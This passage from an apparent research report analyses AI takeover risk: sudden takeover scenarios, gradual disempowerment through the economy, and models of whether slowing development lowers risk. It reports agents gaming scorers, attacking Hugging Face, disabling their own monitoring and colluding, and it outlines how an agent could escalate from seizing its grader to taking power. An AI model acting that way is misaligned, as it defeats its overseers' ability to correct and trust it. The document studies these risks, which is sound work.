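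| Date | Christiano's estimate | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 10–20% chance of a takeover that kills many or most people | None stated, and no date | Fortune |
| November 2026 | "High risk" of a takeover within three years, and "meaningful risk" within 6 to 12 months | With realistic policy responses | Christiano and Wiblin |
| November 2026 | "Something like a coin flip" | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | Christiano and Wiblin |
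| November 2026 | Closer to 10% than to 1% within a year | Significantly more than 10% if developers go at full speed | Patel |
| November 2026 | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year | Current trajectory, without slowing down | Patel |

On his figures, a takeover within a year would probably not happen, even if companies carried on as they were. If superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within the year, and half of such cases end in a takeover, the risk is about 17%. This calculation is not his, but it agrees with his "significantly more" than 10%. He also varied the interval slightly, and BetaKit quotes him as saying "six to 18 months" in his second lecture.

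He stressed that no quantitative model or comparable class of past events can produce such a number, so the odds are only his opinion. His reasons for changing his mind are more informative. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes him as saying that things moved "way faster than I anticipated". He gave two recent reasons: how well AI systems had done on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. METR's report was also the main reason the AI Futures Project moved its forecast, so the two warnings are not independent evidence.

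If Christiano's new fear came true in 2027, the years of 19% growth would not come first as a warning.

### From cheating on a test to overthrowing a government

Christiano worries about a takeover that could begin without a patient plan. Christiano and Wiblin explain that training methods produce systems that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. They say the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely.

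With far more capable agents, an attack of that kind might not stop at one company. thezvi argues that an agent with a sufficiently difficult task may do best by taking over the program that grades it. To keep that control, it may also have to take over the company's systems or hide what it has done, and it might then need more power to stop anyone from undoing it.

thezvi finds this plausible but suspects that many people do not believe the last step. He lists several ways the sequence could end earlier. The agent might get its high score and have no further use for power. It might hold back because of the risks. People might notice before the damage became irreversible. The 2026 incidents support the last possibility, since OpenAI did regain control, although Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

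This helps explain why Christiano's interval is much shorter than the one in *AI 2027*. An agent that takes power to protect a score may act as soon as it can, before making sure it can survive without people. It would also meet Christiano's definition of a takeover as soon as it could overrule everyone else, even if people still ran the power stations for it.

Christiano also expects that people would struggle to understand what was happening. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes his warning that an AI system could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. If a government then tried to shut AI down, ordinary people could not tell whether an AI was out of control or a government or company was abusing its power. Such confusion is easier to believe given that, months after the attempts to hack a Canadian government website,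 nobody had traced them to a company.

Gary Marcus, a researcher and prominent critic of the AI industry, sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. He accepts that AI could make cyberattacks and biological weapons more dangerous. His objection is a strong one to claims of imminent extinction, but a weaker one to claims of a takeover as Christiano defines it, because people could survive that.

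### Experiments that intelligence cannot hurry

A system that tried to take control using new physical technology would have to test its ideas, and many experiments take a fixed amount of time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that this makes such a takeover implausible within minutes, days or a couple of weeks. He gives the example of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 but could not confirm until experiments detected it in 2012.

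He illustrates the argument with a computer simulation. An agent looks for improvements in a pool of ideas, some of which become available only after others have succeeded. At each step it picks one idea and tests it. Its intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best idea available. Otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the available ideas would help, the chance of picking a helpful one is

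π = β + (1 − β) · r

In Luuk's main comparison, the superintelligent agent's speed advantage grows as helpful ideas become rarer. The ordinary agent has a β of 0.1 and the superintelligent agent 0.9. If half the ideas help, their chances of success are 0.55 and 0.95, so the superintelligent agent is about 1.7 times as fast. If only one idea in 50 helps, their chances are about 0.12 and 0.90, and it is about 7.6 times as fast.

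The simulation gave similar results. On an easy problem, with no useless ideas added to the pool, the superintelligent agent was 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary agent. On a hard problem, with three useless ideas for every real one, it was 7.5 times as fast. The superintelligent agent took about the same time on both, 12 and 13 steps, so the ordinary agent must have needed about 22 steps on the easy problem and nearly 100 on the hard one.

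Luuk proves that the speed-up in his model cannot exceed the ratio of the two values of β, here 0.9/0.1 = 9, but this limit depends on the values he chose. With a baseline agent that picks almost at random, the limit rises to 1,000, and the superintelligent agent is up to 82 times as fast. Nobody has measured β for a human laboratory or an AI system, so the simulation provides no estimate of how much faster superintelligent research would be.

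How long each test takes matters more than the ceiling. In the version that represents physical experiments, each test takes 100 units of time, and even an agent that always picks the best idea needs 902 units, or about nine tests in a row. If a test took a month, this agent would finish in nine months, while the ordinary agent would need about seven years. If a test took a week, the agent that picks the best ideas would finish in about two months. Luuk concludes that major breakthroughs take months to years. In *AI 2027*, the systems have more than two years after superintelligence, so his argument does not rule that scenario out.

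Some features of the model make progress slower than it might be in reality. The agent tests one idea at a time, whereas millions of copies could run many tests at once. Greater intelligence also doesn't help the agent design quicker tests or learn more from existing data. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone and the reuse of earlier results. Other features make progress faster than it would be in reality. The agent always recognises the best untested idea, which is unrealistic, and nobody in the simulation tries to stop it.

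The simulation therefore counts more against Bostrom's argument than Karnofsky's. It suggests limits on what one brilliant system could invent in a short time, but Karnofsky's systems would not need to invent anything if existing technology were enough. Luuk accepts that a system could exploit flaws in existing infrastructure and that software can be tested at the speed of computers, so he recommends restricting what AI systems can do without independent approval. In the digital version of the simulation, the superintelligent agent's advantage fell from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold when he added ten steps that needed slow authorisation. Such approvals help only if a system cannot get around them, and OpenAI's agents disabled their own monitoring in October.

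A more practical limit is that, until capable robots are common, an AI system would need people to do physical work for it, knowingly or not. Clark described a tactile technology from Meta as "the hands that a superintelligence needs to take over the world". Patel reports Christiano's view that even a system trained entirely in a data centre could have abilities that left people little chance of controlling it. That seems more plausible for hacking and persuasion than for work that depends on how particular machines and materials behave.

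### Whether the systems would cooperate

Karnofsky's argument would fail if the copies worked against each other. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks there would be few separate sides. He told 80,000 Hours that if one to five companies each had one to three leading models, a million copies of each would amount to only about ten minds, which would decide almost everything.

But copies with the same training can still have conflicting objectives. Copies that each wanted the highest score for themselves might compete, while copies that all wanted the same change in the world would have reason to cooperate. The attack on Hugging Face supports both views. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined it, including some whose own tasks suffered as a result, but about 500 did not. All of them were taking tests for the same company, so the attack is poor evidence of how agents from rival companies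 would behave.

*AI 2027* imagines a deal between rival misaligned AI systems in the United States and China. The systems arrange what looks like an agreement between the two countries, and combine their goals in systems that run on new chips. For such a deal to work, each side has to trust the other to keep its promises. Either might do better by exposing the other to people, particularly if people could offer it something in return.

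Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host who worked in finance for almost 20 years, has more faith in competition. In Shapira's *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he calls AI a "multiplayer game" in which somebody has to pay for every data centre, so no single system could take control of the future. This is a reasonable objection to scenarios in which a system must expand greatly before it can win. It matters less if a company has already bought the computers running millions of misaligned copies. Competition between AI systems would not necessarily keep people in control either, because the systems could be competing for power that people had already lost.

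A different reply is that the systems might not want to harm people. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people, and how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They agreed that even a 20% chance requires a serious plan.

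### Defenders with AI of their own

People facing misaligned systems could use other AI systems to find security flaws, watch for attacks and help decide what to do. Craig Kaplan, who has built intelligent systems since the 1980s, thinks networks of many AI systems would be safer because the systems could check each other's work faster than people can think. In Shapira's *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, Kaplan puts the risk of doom at 10% now and believes his plan could reduce it a thousandfold.

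Defenders would start with big advantages. They own the data centres, can cut off power and can see much of what AI systems write. They can also give the defending systems more computing power than an escaped system could easily obtain. These advantages would help much less against a system that a company is still using to protect its own network than against one attacking from outside.

The defending systems would also have to be trustworthy. If a company used copies of the attacking model as defenders, they might have the same fault. Models from another company would be less likely to share it, but similar training methods can produce similar faults. Antena 3 reports that Christiano warned in his lectures that nobody has yet shown that less capable models can reliably supervise more capable ones.

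An older model that people had tested for months might be the safest defender, as long as it was not too far behind. At the pace of late 2026, a six-month-old model could still be useful. By the end of Chan and colleagues' 17-month schedule, software quality would have risen about fiftyfold in the six months since the company trained such a model.

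## How control could be lost gradually through the economy

In a sudden takeover, AI systems take power that people are trying to keep. People might also give power away gradually, because each decision they hand to AI makes a firm richer or a government more effective. Eventually they might lose control of the systems they depend on without being attacked.

The best-known accounts of how humans could gradually lose control through the economy come from Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch, and Jan Kulveit and his co-authors. They disagree about what would drive the process and whether the AI systems would have to be misaligned.

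### Systems that optimise what people can measure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep whatever works. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because there is no quick result to show whether the advice was good.

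Machine learning is a very powerful form of trial and error, so Christiano expects it to widen this gap. AI systems would become much better at raising profits and lowering reported crime, but not at achieving what those numbers are supposed to represent. A police force run this way might first prevent more crimes, then discover that it can also lower the number reported by suppressing complaints.

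For a while, people would notice such problems, choose better measures and ban the worst abuses. As the economy became more complex, this work would become too hard for them, so they would hand it to AI systems that again optimised something measurable. Millions of systems would resist large reforms because the reforms would frustrate their goals. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and the early stages would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

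The second half of his post describes AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well in training because good results would help it gain influence, and it might then make itself useful for years. Meanwhile, the economy would come to depend so heavily on automation that people could not recover if many systems failed together. During a war or a serious cyberattack, influence-seeking systems might gain more by taking what they could than by continuing to cooperate. People could also lose control without violence, if military leaders gave an order and the automated forces ignored it.

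Christiano presents both halves as consequences of failing to build AI that tries to do what people want. But the first requires only a mild form of misalignment, in which a system pursues a numerical target that is a poor guide to what people wanted, while the second requires systems with objectives of their own.

The mechanism in the first half is familiar, since companies and governments have long chased misleading targets. Because they have survived doing so, Christiano's argument depends on AI exploiting bad measures faster than people can replace them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn how their scorer worked are an extreme example of pursuing a measure, but they did it in a test that lasted days rather than in an economy.

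### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or AI system is the cause.

In one story, companies adopt AI management assistants. The more a company automates, the faster it can negotiate and deliver. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade with one another, and manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything join them. Together they form a "production web" that can run without input from other companies. Their human board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are not serving people, the factories are well defended and people rely on them for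 basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy resources that people need to survive but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch calls the force behind this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that continues regardless of who fills the roles in it. The process here is the competitive pressure to produce. If one board installed a more cautious automated chief executive, its company would lose business to the others, and the web of companies would carry on.

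Commenters on the post doubted that this could happen with aligned systems. They argued that if each company's AI faithfully served its shareholders, it would spend the company's wealth as they wished and would surely keep them supplied with food and air. Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition could weaken it. An automated chief executive might at first check its decisions with the board. Because the checks slow the company down, the board might then tell it to stop asking, even after it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. All the boards would prefer that every company kept the checks, but each fears being the only one to do so.

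He also pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, so a tiny flaw can matter if it compounds. This assumes that each small departure builds on the last and nobody corrects any of them, which is too pessimistic for most companies.

Critch's reply explains well how obedient systems could end up with little supervision. It is less convincing that people would die as a result, because a system that still cared about its owners would have a strong reason to keep them alive. The disagreement is partly about how many resources it takes to look after people. Critch accepts that the amount would be tiny in the long run, but thinks that companies that ignored human values could outcompete others early on, before anyone had agreed on rules to stop them.

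### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if each AI system did what its user asked. In its account, institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, companies need workers, and culture has depended on people to create it and pass it on. If AI did all this work, people could lose much of their influence without any change in the law.

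Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which fund themselves from oil or other resources and depend less on taxing their citizens. Such governments have less reason to respond to what their citizens want. If AI produced most of the wealth, every government could be in that position. The comparison has limits, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. However, Norway still needs its people to work, unlike a fully automated state.

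The losses could also reinforce each other. Automated companies could use their wealth to influence politics, and governments that depended on taxing them would write rules in their favor. Culture made largely by AI could make both seem normal. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi expects people to keep voluntarily giving AI more power even if developers manage to align it with its users. He thinks humanity would probably not survive long after that.

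If this account is right, fixing the AI systems' objectives would not be enough, because nothing would be wrong with the systems themselves. Correction would take as long as changing laws, companies and habits, which is usually years.

### What going back would cost

Suppose a country lets AI make most of its decisions about investment, production and public spending. Its economy then grows by 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, while a rival that keeps people in charge grows by 3%. Suppose also that if people took these decisions back, output would fall to the level it would have reached had they never given them up.

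| Years since the handover | Output with AI in charge | Output if people took over again | Share of output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | 130 | 103 | 21% |
| 2 | 169 | 106 | 37% |
| 3 | 220 | 109 | 50% |
| 4 | 286 | 113 | 61% |
| 5 | 371 | 116 | 69% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a decision that costs nothing to reverse at first can become very expensive to reverse. If voters approve the handover and cannot reverse it for four years, reversing it will then cost 61% of output. The country would still be richer than at the start, but its pensions, debts and armed forces would by then depend on the larger economy. If a rival had also handed decisions to AI, a country that reversed alone after three years would have an economy half the size of its rival's. Christiano expects states that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily for this reason.

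Assuming that all the extra output would disappear is pessimistic, because the factories would still be there. If people could keep half of the extra output, the loss after three years would be 25% instead of 50%. But people who no longer make decisions get worse at making them. If the output they could manage fell by 10% a year instead of growing by 3%, then after less than two years, going back to human management would halve the economy.

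How quickly an economy becomes dependent on AI is determined mostly by how much AI raises growth. If AI raised growth only from 3% to 5% a year, it would take 36 years before giving up AI meant losing half of output. It would take about five years if growth rose to 19%, the pace of Christiano's "slow takeoff", and about one year if the economy doubled annually. A gradual loss of control, in which no single event decides the outcome, may therefore still take only a few years. For the early years of a boom, five years is probably more realistic than one, since Binder expects physical output to grow by less than 30% a year at first. But a single company could outgrow its competitors and become unable to give up AI long before its country did.

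In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano described an obstacle other than money to taking work back from AI. Once people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, those employees could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI system that did not want to go back.

The example also assumes that growth continues without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar paper, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption the gradual accounts share. A war, a chip shortage or a public backlash could stop growth while going back is still easy.

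Very fast progress could make a gradual loss of control less likely. Christiano writes that the faster things go, the less likely AI is to spread widely before the crisis, which would then occur inside an AI laboratory. But a gradual loss of control could also make a sudden one more likely. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* argues that AI systems would find it easier to gather the resources to disempower people if people had already given them crucial roles in the economy.

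### Owners and voters who keep their legal rights

Shareholders would still own the companies and voters would still choose the government, but the legal power to order a change does not guarantee control. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave the example of kings, who once had absolute power and owned everything but became figureheads with very little room to manoeuvre. Kings lost their power to other people, however, and usually over centuries. Christiano imagines something similar happening to investors, who would use their profits to try to change the world while their advisers manipulated them into thinking they had succeeded.

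Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, has more confidence in voters. Some fear that AI will create a "permanent underclass" whose work has no value. In his July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak argues that this could not last in a democracy, because the government would have to respond if most voters suffered.

He is less sure that democracy would last. AIs that replaced government officials would not leak information, report wrongdoing or resign if a government told them to go after its opponents. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument, since the need for human cooperation is one restraint on a government. Congress and the courts have also adopted AI more slowly than the executive branch they are supposed to check.

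### Advisers who could warn people

Warnings from AI systems may not prevent a gradual loss of control, because a warning is useful only if people can afford to act on it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) asks why people could not respond to the problems as they emerged, and an AI system capable of running a company should be able to tell its owners that they are losing control. In Critch's scenario, the automated chief executive warns the board, and the board tells it to carry on. In the worked example, acting on the warning leaves output 21% lower after one year and 50% lower after three.

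Barak also doubts that extra time would automatically help society adapt. A slow loss of control looks more like climate change, which is gradual and politically disputed, than like COVID-19. Governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change.

The response could even make matters worse. Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of several problems rather than one event. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and companies build fewer data centres. Computing power becomes scarce and goes to the richest customers. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the US government restricts the best models to AI laboratories and national security. China starts its own secret programme, and one side eventually strikes first because it believes it has a temporary lead. Misaligned systems play only a small part in this example, and people make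 nearly all the important decisions.

### Trustworthy and aligned systems

Competition should reward companies that build trustworthy agents, because customers do not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its permissions. This probably works for faults that customers can see. But Christiano argues that if people give more influence to systems that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best way for a system to gain influence. People would need checks that the systems could not outsmart. Customers also judge a system mainly by what it does for them, so a company may be delighted with an AI lobbyist that wins it favourable rules that harm everyone else.

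Barak thinks other AI systems can do much of the checking. He says today's models have "bounded misalignment", meaning they may misunderstand a task or cheat at it but do not secretly pursue an unrelated goal. If that is right, a model told to monitor another would not conspire with it, and companies could use their strongest models as monitors. An AI monitor could also read every document a government produced, and its operators could then erase its memory to protect secrets. Barak wants oversight bodies, the press and ordinary citizens to have access to strong models for this work.

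Barak wrote this before investigators reported how the agents in the Hugging Face attack had helped each other. None of those agents had the job of watching the others, so the attack does not refute his argument, but it makes collusion between systems with separate assignments easier to imagine. He acknowledges that more capable models might start to scheme.

A more ambitious hope is that aligned AI could give people more control than they have now. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, that aligned AI could handle many complex problems better, and that refusing to hand it control might be a grave mistake. The essay also suggests that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

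Critics reply that this depends on whom the AI is aligned with. If AI officials were loyal to the state as an institution, nobody in particular would have real power over them. If they were loyal to the president, they could make the president a dictator. Barak also opposes giving control to a "good" AI, and thinks a future under AI rule would be bad even if everyone were well off.

Aligned systems could still help with the problem in Critch's story, where every board wants to keep its checks but none wants to be the only one to keep them. Critch thinks research on how automated companies and countries could agree to keep such checks would do more good than further work on alignment. He worries that AI will make it easier to agree on simple goals, such as more production, than on what people value.

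### The dispute over handing power to AI

In November 2026, the leading AI companies argued publicly over this question. Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026) reported early in the month that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned against surrendering decisions to advanced AI. On 25 November, Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that many people inside Anthropic believed humanity should eventually give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The report also mentioned an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", according to *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), an Axios follow-up reprinted by Ya Libnan.

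Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes in full. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that supporters of autocracy have always claimed it makes better decisions than democracy, and that even if they were right, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He thinks the same applies to government by AI.

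Amodei distinguished this from letting AI do particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks handing over such jobs is often desirable but sometimes needs limits, for instance when AI builds new AI. He also suggested slowing some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt. In his view, governments, companies and individuals should each make some of these choices, with no single authority making them all.

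That is a reasonable way to decide about each job, but it leaves nobody responsible for the combined effect. In the gradual accounts, many sensible decisions to automate individual tasks could add up to a transfer of power that nobody chose.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the expectation of a handover was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though not everyone who held it liked it. Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. He has a point about the products, since OpenAI's agents also take over more of people's work with each version. *Being Against Handoverism*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who says that opposing a handover in principle is easy, but that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI whatever their original goal. The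 competitive pressure Critch describes would also push organisations to hand over more to AI.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that AI should maximise human empowerment, and that this was a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they proposed industry-wide standards under which the limits would rise over time and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. It also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future.

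OpenAI justified the limits by saying that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues argue. But limiting AI's intelligence does not limit how many decisions people hand to it. The country in the worked example could become unable to go back even if its AI were no more intelligent than a good human manager, as long as the AI was fast and cheap enough to outgrow the alternatives.

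Other critics thought the companies were avoiding the more basic question of whether to build such AI at all. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a democratic process would start by deciding this, and that nobody had voted for such AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi accepts that most AI companies do not want a handover, but says they have no better plan. He describes a later post in which Barak proposed using AI monitoring to keep people in charge, and agrees with Barak that the current path would not achieve this. The only less bad alternative thezvi knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

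## Whether slower development lowers the risk

Not building superintelligent AI would give people the most time to correct a fault. A milder proposal is to build more capable systems more slowly, which would give developers longer to fix a misaligned objective before the next system arrived. But people would also be exposed for longer to systems that are already dangerous, so slowing down would not necessarily make a catastrophe less likely.

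### Danger per month and danger per step

The economist Li Gan, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), models this trade-off. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the code, and says he checked the output. The model covers a takeoff that starts with an Automated Coder and ends with AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of control. Its hazard, λ, is the rate per month at which it happens, given that it has not happened yet:

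λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

F is capability, which rises from 0 to 1 during the takeoff. The state hazard, h(F), is the danger per month of having a system with capability F in use. The step hazard, k(F), is the danger of training a stronger system, per unit of capability gained, so the formula multiplies it by the speed of progress, dF/dt. Gan compares these to the dangers of climbing a mountain, where each day spent high up is risky and so is each stretch climbed. S is safety knowledge, such as methods for aligning and testing AI systems. Adding 0.69 to S halves both hazards.

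If a company develops AI at half the speed and learns nothing about safety, the step hazard per month halves but the takeoff lasts twice as long, so the total step hazard stays the same. The total state hazard doubles because each system is in use for twice as long, so slowing down increases the overall risk. If safety knowledge grows with time, however, the company knows more when it reaches each level of capability, which lowers both kinds of hazard. Slowing down helps if this gain outweighs the extra months of exposure.

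The balance changes during the takeoff. The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over all months, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's scenario, H is 1.39 at full speed, so the probability is 75%. A month of safety research at the usual level of effort reduces all later hazard by 8.3%. The next table applies his formulas to a one-month pause in capability research, after which the company resumes the same path.

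| When the pause begins | Hazard added by waiting | Later hazard removed | Net change in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.002 | 0.114 | −0.11 |
| Month 15, halfway up the capability scale | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| Ten days before the end | 0.36 | 0.03 | +0.33 |

A pause at the start adds almost no risk, because the systems are still fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead. Pausing just before the end is a serious mistake, because the most dangerous system stays in use and there is little later hazard left to reduce. The company could avoid most of the extra exposure by switching that system off or going back to an older one, but the model does not include these options.

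The table also assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout. If stronger systems make it more productive, a later pause is worth more, as Gan notes in discussing a model by Bostrom. Amodei makes a related argument in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*, he thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too limited for serious study of deception or loss of control. He now thinks an extra year or two could be especially valuable.

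### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan stresses that his numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. He took five of them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project:

- At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months.
- The probability of catastrophe during it is 75%.
- Government caps on each company's risk, judged by outside assessors, would lower this to about 40%.
- Three companies are at the frontier.
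- The leading country can afford about a year of delay before a rival catches up.

Gan added his own assumptions that half of the hazard at full speed is state hazard and that three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the upper half of the capability scale. Because progress accelerates, the takeoff covers that upper half in its last three months. The model therefore provides no evidence that danger is concentrated in those months, because that concentration is an input.

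The same is true of the 8.3%. Gan treated the AI Futures Project's 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, then calculated how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to have that result. The model can show what follows if safety research is that productive, but not whether it is, and nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

### Why halving research costs only four months

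A company that halves its research effort does not take twice as long. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan gives a formula for the length of the takeoff, T, in months, when a company devotes a share x of its computing power to capability research. With his numbers, it is

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50% / x) · (2^(18/12) − 1)

At x = 50%, the formula returns the assumed 18 months. At 25%, the square root is 1.41 and the last bracket is 1.83, so the right side is 3.59 and T is 22.1 months.

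Gan assumes diminishing returns to research effort, so half the computing power still produces about 71% of the speed. That alone would make the takeoff 25.5 months long, compared with 36 months if progress slowed in proportion to effort. The takeoff is shorter still because the company's computing power doubles every six months regardless of its pace, so a slower company has more of it at each stage.

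A modest cut to the company's research share would lengthen the takeoff only slightly. To stretch the takeoff to 30 months, the company would have to cut that share from 50% to 7.7%.

### Why companies race

Using the same takeoff, Gan calculates how much a month of delay would have to reduce the hazard before each of three competing companies would accept it. If all three had to slow down together, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points in cumulative hazard would make up for receiving the profits a month later. But a company deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard it creates, which triples the required reduction to 0.75 points. It also fears losing the market to whoever arrives first, which adds another 7.5 points. Racing companies therefore refuse to wait unless a month of delay removes about 8.3 points of hazard, 33 times the reduction needed when all three have to slow down.

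| Case | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies, with no prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most a year of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

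Gan chose the strength of the competition to make the companies race at the speed in the first row, so that row is not a finding. The last row is more informative but hard to take literally. A research share of 0.06% is close to a complete halt, and the takeoff still ends after 69 months only because computing power grows almost 3,000-fold over that time. Investors might not pay for so many chips if much better models were nearly six years away.

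In every row, safety research gets 5% of computing power. If the common rule also raised this share to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%.

If only one company slowed down, the risk would fall far less. If a single company adopted the 0.06% share, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. Gan also finds that if each company published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. He notes that foreign rivals could read the findings too.

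Gan reruns the model with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%. Its research share would be 0.72%, which implies a takeoff of about four years under the formula. The benefit shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and competition for the market explains less of it.

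The racing model does not apply if the full-speed risk is below about 12%. Companies would then worry so little about catastrophe that they would move faster than Gan assumes, even without a prize for arriving early. In surveys, AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, so his detailed results about racing do not apply at the risk a typical respondent estimates. The basic point that each company counts only part of the danger would still hold.

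### What companies do with the extra time

The AI Futures Project lists four ways to slow a leading company, with example numbers, which Gan compares:

- The company stops improving its most capable systems for a while and uses all its computing power to serve customers.
- It devotes at least 70% of its computing power to customers and 25% to published safety research.
- Its researchers may use only AI models that are at least nine months old.
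- It may cause at most a 1% risk of an existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors.

The fourth rule is less strict than it sounds, because if three companies stayed at its limit for a year, the total risk would be about 30%. It also requires assessors to measure a danger that nobody knows how to measure. The other rules cover things an inspector could check, such as what a company's chips are doing, but how much risk would result is uncertain.

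Gan tests whether a regulator could promise to limit both the danger and the delay. His limit on the danger is about 1.6% per company per month. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be 57 times the combined limit for three companies, so it would have to halve almost six times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months, which fits into the 30 available. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take 34 months, and no rule could keep both promises.

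He then constructs a policy that could keep them. The company does only safety research for a year, while its computing power quadruples. It can then follow the original development path using one-eighth of that power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. The takeoff takes 30 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed.

The common rule with a year of delay also took 30 months, but left a risk of 47% because safety research received only 5% of computing power. In this model, therefore, how companies use the extra time matters more than the delay itself. The drawback is that customers would receive no service for two and a half years. Over five years they would lose only 13% of the total value, because most of it comes later, but no company could easily survive this interruption without outside support.

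### What people would lose by waiting

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asked how much existential risk people should accept in return for the growth AI might bring. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer, and on whether AI would also lengthen their lives.

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that faster growth can lower the total risk, because a society that advances quickly spends less time at each dangerous stage and a richer society is willing to give up more consumption for safety. As Gan notes, they also separate the risk that comes with time from the risk that comes with progress. Their conclusion differs from his mainly because they differ on what produces safety. Slowing growth delays safety if it comes from wealth, but slowing down helps if safety depends on months of research into systems that already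 exist. The second case seems closer to correcting a misaligned AI system within a year or two, when the economy would have little time to grow.

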